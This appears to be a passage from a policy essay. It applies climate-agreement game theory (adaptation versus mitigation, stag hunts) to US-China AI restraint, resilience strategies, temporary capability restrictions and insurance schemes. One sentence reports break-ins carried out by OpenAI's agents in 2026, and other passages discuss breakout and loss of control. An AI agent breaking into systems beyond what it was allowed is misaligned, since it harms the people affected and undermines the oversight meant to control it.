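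When adaptation is expensive, countries respond to higher emissions elsewhere by cutting their own, so a country that leaves a climate agreement can count on the others to offset some of its emissions. When adaptation is cheap, the others rely more on protecting themselves, and a country gains less by leaving. It still gains something, so the agreement needs a penalty for leaving, such as a trade restriction. Cheaper adaptation reduces the necessary penalty by about a third, but it also leads the countries to agree on much weaker cuts.

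Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, ask when adaptation would bring more countries into an agreement. When other countries cut emissions, there is less warming left to prevent, so a country's own cuts are worth less. But the country also adapts less, and a less protected country gains more from each cut. If the second effect is stronger, each country responds to others' cuts by cutting more itself.

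They ran simulations with ten identical countries:

| How a country that can adapt responds to others' cuts | Simulations | Members without adaptation | Members with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts more (first model) | 2,620 | 3 | 3 in 2,616 cases, all 10 in 4 |
| Cuts more (second model) | 18,676 | 2 | 3 in every case |
| Cuts more (second model, wider range of adaptation costs) | 3,967 | 2 | 3 in 3,961 cases, all 10 in 6 |
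| Cuts less (second model) | 1,701 | 2 | No agreement in 1,596 cases, 2 in 105 |

Adaptation can therefore produce a universal agreement, but it did so in only ten of more than 25,000 simulations in which countries matched one another's cuts. When countries did not match cuts, adaptation usually prevented the small agreement that would otherwise have formed.

In the first model, the universal agreements raised the countries' total payoff by only 1.4 percent compared with no agreement, whereas the three-member agreements without adaptation raised it by 50 percent. Most of the benefit came from adaptation, which on average multiplied the total payoff by 4.6 when no countries cooperated and by only 1.07 when they all did. In stag hunt terms, adaptation improved the outcome of joint racing far more than that of joint restraint.

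The order of decisions matters too. Benchekroun and colleagues assume that countries choose their emissions before they adapt, or at the same time. A country that adapts first can build so many defences that it has little reason to cut its emissions, and leave more of the cutting to others. Countries often have to adapt first, because dams and canals take years to build.

Borrero and Rubio study that order and assume that adaptation can never remove the whole problem. In their model, an agreement among a hundred countries is stable only if adaptation removes 99.96 percent of the damage from each extra unit of emissions. Otherwise only three countries sign. If countries coordinate their adaptation but each sets its own emissions, the number can rise to at most six.

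### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A country that cuts emissions while others pollute pays for its cuts and still suffers from the warming, but the polluters gain no power over it. In AI development, a rival can gain power over a developer or state that holds back. Defences that limit what the rival can do with its lead might therefore help cooperation more than dikes do in the climate models.

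The possibility of breakout weakens this hope. A country that leaves a climate agreement gains a little more income each year, so a modest fall in that gain can persuade it to stay. If leaving an AI agreement offered a chance of permanent dominance, cheaper defences would have to reduce the expected gain a great deal to change a country's decision.

The climate models also assume that damage grows smoothly and that each additional defence removes some of it. Defences against AI might remove most of the everyday harm but none of the risk from a single catastrophic event. Countries would then feel much safer than they were and be less willing to accept limits on the remaining danger.

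Other differences favour restraint. In Bayramoglu and colleagues' model, one country's cuts encourage another's only if countries can adapt, but in a stag hunt one developer's restraint makes its rival's more worthwhile even without adaptation. Bayramoglu and colleagues also assume that when one member leaves an agreement the others stay, which they call the "weakest possible punishment". If China left an AI agreement, the United States probably would too, and China would have to consider that before leaving.

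The models give no reason to expect that defences alone will bring the United States and China into a restraint regime. They also don't show that defences necessarily prevent one, because the results depend on the kind of defence and the order of decisions.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. It has four parts:

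- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new capabilities to dominate other countries.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI projects in China and elsewhere, and improves its ability to detect accidents and trace attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
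- It protects its infrastructure, trains its population, prepares to work through disruption, and disperses its data centres so that no single strike could disable them.

The "restraint" in Mazarr's plan is a promise not to attack. The plan sets no limit on development, so both countries could keep racing under it. Its defences would help a country that fell behind, but they would also make the race more bearable. If the scores for those two outcomes rose equally, break-even confidence in the stag hunt would stay at two thirds. The plan might therefore prevent a war over AI without bringing the two countries closer to a restraint regime.

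The plan works only if AI advances gradually and unevenly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many of the benefits taking years to arrive. Neither country would then face a moment when it had to strike or lose everything. He accepts that this could change if a single threshold appeared and one side faced strategic defeat.

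The events of 2026 support part of his view. He expected a series of separate incidents, including some in which AI systems cause unintended harm. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents fit that description. But AI's growing role in building its successors makes a sudden lead easier to imagine. Both governments also have to believe that change will be gradual, because a false fear of sudden defeat can start a war as easily as a justified one.

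The safest order begins with the promises, better intelligence, and defences that nobody could mistake for preparations to attack, such as backup power and disaster planning. Protected data centres should come later, once each side can see that the other is not preparing a breakout, because they would also shield a breakout from sabotage. Mazarr does not set out this order, and he acknowledges that trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem.

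### Short restrictions that buy time

Developers could also lengthen the adaptation buffer by restricting access to a dangerous capability for a limited period, as Toner recommends. She has found that many people who call for tight control of AI, when pressed, want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two.

How long a restriction must last depends on how early defenders start work. Suppose a defence takes 18 months to put in place, and a capability would otherwise become widely available seven months after it first appears. Defenders who start when it appears need an 11-month restriction. If forecasters warn them six months earlier and they start at once, they need five months. With a year's warning, they need no restriction.

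Some of that time has already passed. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. She suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many germs, including a universal flu vaccine.

A short restriction works only if it covers the models attackers would otherwise use, including Chinese open-weight models. Somebody also has to pay for the defensive work, or defenders will be no better prepared when the restriction ends than when it began. And the work must be possible to finish. A power company can finish installing manual controls, but it can't finish defending its software if attackers' tools keep improving. To reduce the risk of loss of control, developers would have to spend the time on alignment and monitoring.

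The warning has to come first, then the defensive work, and then the restriction if the work won't be finished in time. An independent party should check that the defences are working before the restriction is lifted. If the restriction ends only after that check, developers who want to release their models have a reason to help pay for the defences, but defenders have less reason to hurry because they stay protected until they finish. A fixed end date puts pressure on defenders, but the model may be released before they are ready. A reasonable compromise would be an end date that an outside body can extend once, for a stated reason.

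### Linking the two routes

Governments could also make the cost of adaptation depend on progress with restraint. *Using adaptation insurance to incentivize climate-change mitigation* describes an untried scheme in which people would buy insurance against climate disasters and pay less as mitigation progressed, giving them an immediate financial reason to support it. For AI, a government could require developers to insure against the harm their models cause, and lower the premiums as the whole industry adopted a shared limit.

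The insurance discount would have to be worth more than the profit from racing, which is doubtful for a company that expects to dominate the market. Insurers would also need to estimate the risk. They might be able to do this for hacking, where claims are frequent, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

Barrett recommends a portfolio of separate climate agreements instead of a single treaty on total emissions, partly because such a treaty is hard to enforce. An AI portfolio might include separate agreements on DNA screening, incident reports and large training runs. If talks on training runs failed, the other agreements would survive.

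A portfolio also makes it easy for governments to sign the agreements that require little of them and postpone the rest. Negotiators should therefore start on training limits at the same time as the easier subjects, even if they expect to finish the limits last. The tests and inspections these limits need could take years to develop, and they will be of little use if work on them begins only after a dangerous model exists.
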